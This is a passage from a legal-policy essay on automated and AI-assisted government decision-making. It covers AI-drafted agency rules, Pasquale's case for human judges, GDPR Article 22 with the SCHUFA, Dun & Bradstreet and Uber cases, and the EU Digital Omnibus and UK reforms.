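Coglianese and Lehr think an agency that uses an automated system to make rules can give adequate reasons by disclosing the system's objective, its inputs and the method that connects them. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical models. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that long-term waste storage would have no environmental impact. Agencies may also withhold trade secrets, so the public might learn what a system was designed to achieve without learning how it calculated its results. An agency cannot count on the same leniency when it decides one person's case, as the Houston teachers' lawsuit showed.

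In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr thought that software might fill in the factual passages of a rule but could not explain its background and purpose. Language models now write all of these parts, and federal agencies have begun to use them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told more than 100 Transportation Department employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. According to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, and its general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

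Other uses are more modest. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Transportation Department plans to do similar sorting. Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made this way.

In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem argues that the reasons a model gives may not be the real basis for its output. An agency therefore cannot be sure that the output does not depend on factors Congress did not want considered, especially if a vendor trained the model on social media posts and keeps the data secret.

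Officials can hide their real reasons too. The Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards, but its staff might consider it anyway. Courts deal with this by checking the agency's procedures. Salem replies that courts do this because government has to use people but doesn't have to use AI. Salem adds that officials swear an oath and have whistleblower protections. This reply is weaker when an official studies the model's draft and adopts its reasoning, because the person who signs the rule has sworn the oath, though much then depends on whether that person thought about the draft before signing.

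Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to explain why it trusts its model, deliberate over the policy and consider the significant public comments. They contrast this with a 2025 plan from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. Even if such routine approval satisfies the limits on delegation, it would be poor evidence of reasoned decision-making. Ascher and Lewis admit that agencies may never go as far as the DOGE plan, and they leave open how the law applies to milder uses.

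In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) expects AI to make agencies easier to understand. He argues that government has become too complicated for judges and voters to follow, partly because of the procedures meant to control it. A recent revision of one air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation. AI could help outsiders search such a record, put it into plain language and find the assumptions the result depends on.

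Caputo would change the law in three ways:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changes a rule would require new public procedure.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise.

Salem's objection does not defeat these proposals, because none of them requires a judge to believe a model's account of itself. An auditor can vary the facts in thousands of test files. This works well for a system that sorts comments or claims, but less well for a model that drafts a single, complicated rule, because there is no large set of similar cases to compare. Caputo hopes that better tools for examining models will let courts check the substance of such decisions, but, as he says, this is speculative.

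The economist James Broughel doubts that agencies would use the technology so well. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

For now, opponents of a rule may not know they have grounds to challenge it. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and that readers may not be able to detect it. Caputo's files would give challengers that information, but only if Congress, the courts or the White House required agencies to keep and disclose them.

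## Requiring a human decision-maker: Pasquale and GDPR Article 22

Pasquale would object to an agency decision that no person made, even if the agency had tested its software, kept good records and explained its results. Those steps would meet most of Coglianese and Lehr's conditions and many of Citron's. Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) sets out four laws: AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns it. A program that took a judge's place would break the first law.

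### Why Pasquale wants a person to judge

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that law depends on the flexibility of language. A standard such as "reasonable care" lets a judge deal with circumstances no legislator foresaw, while a programmer has to remove the ambiguity before the code will run. He expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, just as attempts to replace every legal standard with a fixed rule have failed.

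Pasquale also wants a particular person to give the reasons for each legal judgment and take responsibility for them. He gives the example of a red-light camera that takes a fine straight from a driver's bank account, with no appeal. No judge's prejudice affects the fine, but the people who wrote the software are now responsible for it, and the driver cannot make them explain themselves.

Language models have weakened the argument about code, because they can apply a vague standard to a claimant's story and answer questions about the result. The argument about responsibility is still as strong as before, because nobody can discipline a model, and an agency could blame it for a decision that no official wants to defend.

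In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), Pasquale adds an argument from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. They think that in a democracy, whoever judges should be someone who could have been the one judged. Unlike a program, which cannot go hungry or be imprisoned, a hearing officer may one day need disability benefits. They value having such a judge even if it makes decisions no more accurate.

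Pasquale concludes that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. Existing law gives him some support. Even in *Goss v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court required schools to tell suspended students the charges and the evidence and let them give their side. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), it held that the official who decides a case must be the one who hears it. Pasquale therefore thinks it would not be enough for officials to collect testimony for a machine to judge.

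He admits that no top court seems to have decided whether a human must do these things. He thinks the requirement is implicit, because all the cases involved people facing other people. But the judges in those cases had no alternative to consider, so their opinions are weak evidence of what they would have said about software.

### Selling the right to a hearing

Even a firm right to a human decision would do little good if agencies could pay people to waive it. Pasquale imagines a state that offers people on disability benefits an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts for signs that they are fit to work. A machine-learning program decides whether they are, and if it ends their benefits, they cannot appeal.

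American courts might or might not enforce such a contract. The Supreme Court has often enforced agreements in which workers gave up the right to sue their employers. But in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), it held that a government cannot create a property right and then decide for itself what procedure is required to take it back. Pasquale recognizes that *Loudermill* may not cover a separate agreement that the recipient accepts voluntarily, and some states already let unions waive public employees' due process rights. He wants courts to refuse to enforce these agreements because he thinks nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they might be better off by some calculation.

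Claimants would find it hard to judge what a hearing is worth, though a libertarian would answer that adults can decide this for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is $1,000 a month and that someone who loses it wrongly needs six months to get it back by applying again. The deal pays $240 a year and the mistake costs $6,000, so the claimant gains on average only if the program raises the yearly risk of a wrongful cutoff by less than 4 percentage points. The claimant cannot estimate that risk, and the state may not have measured it.

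### The cost of insisting on a person

Human judges are slow and inconsistent, and there are too few of them. Pasquale himself cites a study by the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. Coglianese also questions how much empathy bureaucracies show, and some benefits offices have high error rates. Pasquale concedes that the worse people do a job, the better a robot looks. He accepts chatbots for fishing licenses, and he says an app that helps people in Maryland seal old criminal records is useful to those who cannot afford a lawyer.

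The shortage is the hardest part of this objection to answer. If an agency had 20 hearing officers who each decided 400 cases a year, it would decide 8,000 in total. If 10,000 people appealed every year, the queue would grow by 2,000 annually, and the people in it might have no income while they waited. Even if a human hearing has value in itself, that does not settle how long people should wait for one.

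Pasquale's view would let agencies partly address this problem by automating only decisions in the claimant's favor. If software approved the 3,000 clearest appeals, the 20 officers could hear the other 7,000 with time to spare. Wisconsin's unemployment agency used its model in roughly this way. The approach costs money when the software wrongly approves claims, and it doesn't help an agency that bought its software to find people to cut off from benefits.

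A human decision-maker must also judge the case independently. If automation bias leads officials to approve whatever the computer recommends, human review delays the claimant's result without changing it.

### How Article 22 works

European law already required some human involvement when Pasquale wrote. The GDPR binds public bodies as well as companies, and Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: an organization makes a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A refusal of housing benefit meets the last condition, while a shoe advertisement ordinarily does not.

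Article 22 permits such a decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization;
- EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If an organization relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Pasquale's $20 deal would therefore fail in the EU, because people who agree to an automated decision keep the right to challenge it. Their consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful when they depend on the agency for their income. Article 22 sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

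These safeguards are weaker than what Pasquale wants. The human arrives after the decision, and only if the person asks.

The exception for national law matters most to public bodies, because it lets a legislature authorize the automation that Article 22 otherwise forbids. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine if another legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor room for judgment in applying the law. Citron similarly argued against automating policies that require discretion.

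A decision can involve no discretion and still depend on disputed facts, such as whether Citron's hypothetical claimant in Colorado was homeless. The German Act deals with this separately, by requiring an agency that uses automation to consider important facts that the person raises and the automated procedure would miss. Germany's rules for social benefits are looser than section 35a, since they allow full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

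### A prohibition or a right to object

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, and lawyers disagreed about whether this is a right that people have to invoke or a prohibition. If people have to invoke it, an agency may automate its decisions until somebody objects, and those who do not know that software decided their case get no protection. If it is a prohibition, an agency that automates its decisions breaks the law from the start unless it can show that an exception applies.

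The word "right" supports the first reading, as does the article's place in a chapter on individual rights. The exceptions support a prohibition, since an organization would hardly need anyone's explicit consent if it could automate decisions until they objected. The EU's data protection authorities adopted this view in guidance finalized in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in 2023.

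Under the same guidance, a token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider the relevant information. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed and found the human involvement little more than symbolic. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research* accepted an agency's routine approval of a private company's figures.

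The European test is hard to apply. To tell whether a review is real, a regulator needs evidence from inside the organization, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

### What three company cases mean for public bodies

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted that argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known the method.

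An agency that buys or borrows a risk score could be in the bank's position. Later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, though counselors at the public employment service were supposed to make the final decision. The Wisconsin court's reason for accepting the score in *Loomis*, that it was only one factor, would not be enough under this test if officials nearly always followed the score. (Criminal courts in the EU come under a separate directive, which contains a similar rule.)

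The Court also wrote that a national law authorizing automated decisions must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the result. Article 22 lists those safeguards only for decisions based on contracts or consent. On this reading, a legislature can still automate a benefits program, but it cannot remove the right to human intervention.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) concerned the explanation a person can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company refused a contract costing about €10 a month to someone who had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain intelligibly how it had used the person's data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed a trade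 secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose.

Public bodies owe the same explanation for decisions under Article 22, unless a law validly restricts it. The Houston teachers had no comparable right and had to sue. An agency could give the kind of explanation the Court described even for an opaque model, by changing facts in the file and rerunning the model. This would help a claimant whose income the agency had recorded wrongly. It would help less if the model's whole approach were wrong, because the claimant would learn which facts change the result but not whether they should.

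In the third case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's system suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently blocked those whose reviews stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed.

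If the decision stands, agencies that automatically freeze payments on suspicion of fraud are at risk, because the authority objected to temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. Under the same rule, California's unemployment office would have needed either a law authorizing its mass stop on payments or a real human review. Fines are a smaller risk for agencies, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Germany generally exempts them, though a regulator can still order an agency to stop.

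### Reform in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under the new text, an organization "may" base a significant decision solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations Article 22 already permits. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

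The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a rule that allows something "only" in three situations forbids it in all others. But people would lose an explicit right, and courts might read the exceptions more generously. EDRi's stronger complaint is that automated decisions about contracts could become normal in hiring and lending.

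The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first rejected the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal of the Article 22 amendments from the Council's February 2026 draft. In April the Council's presidency restored a milder amendment. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), this version kept the prohibition, the exceptions and the words "right not to be subject," and moved the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law.

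The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this approach. Under its recital, a company may automate a decision that a human could also make, but should choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

The Council agreed on its negotiating mandate on October 21, 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes to the rules on AI training, cookies and security incidents, but mentions none to Article 22. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that a late amendment to the GDPR part added a review of the burden on small companies. The June wording is therefore probably still close to the Council's position. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position,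 which it has not yet done. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

Public bodies have less at stake in these negotiations than companies do. They rarely make benefit or tax decisions under a contract, and both the Commission's proposal and the Council's June draft would keep the exception for decisions that national law authorizes.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that help courts research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Such systems are subject to duties such as record-keeping and human oversight, and the Act's recitals add that a human must make the final decision. The duties apply from December 2, 2027, the later date proposed in the amendments that Digital Watch describes in *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

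The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposes. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of its version have replaced Article 22. An organization with a lawful basis for using someone's data can now generally use software alone to make significant decisions about them, even if none of the three old exceptions applies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so an agency that decides disability claims from medical records has less freedom to automate than one that checks incomes.

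The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The new articles define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement," and ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. For many public decisions, the UK has moved from restricting automation in advance to offering human review afterwards. A claimant whose benefits stop by mistake can ask for a person to review the case, but these articles, unlike *Goldberg*, do not require the agency to keep paying in the meantime.
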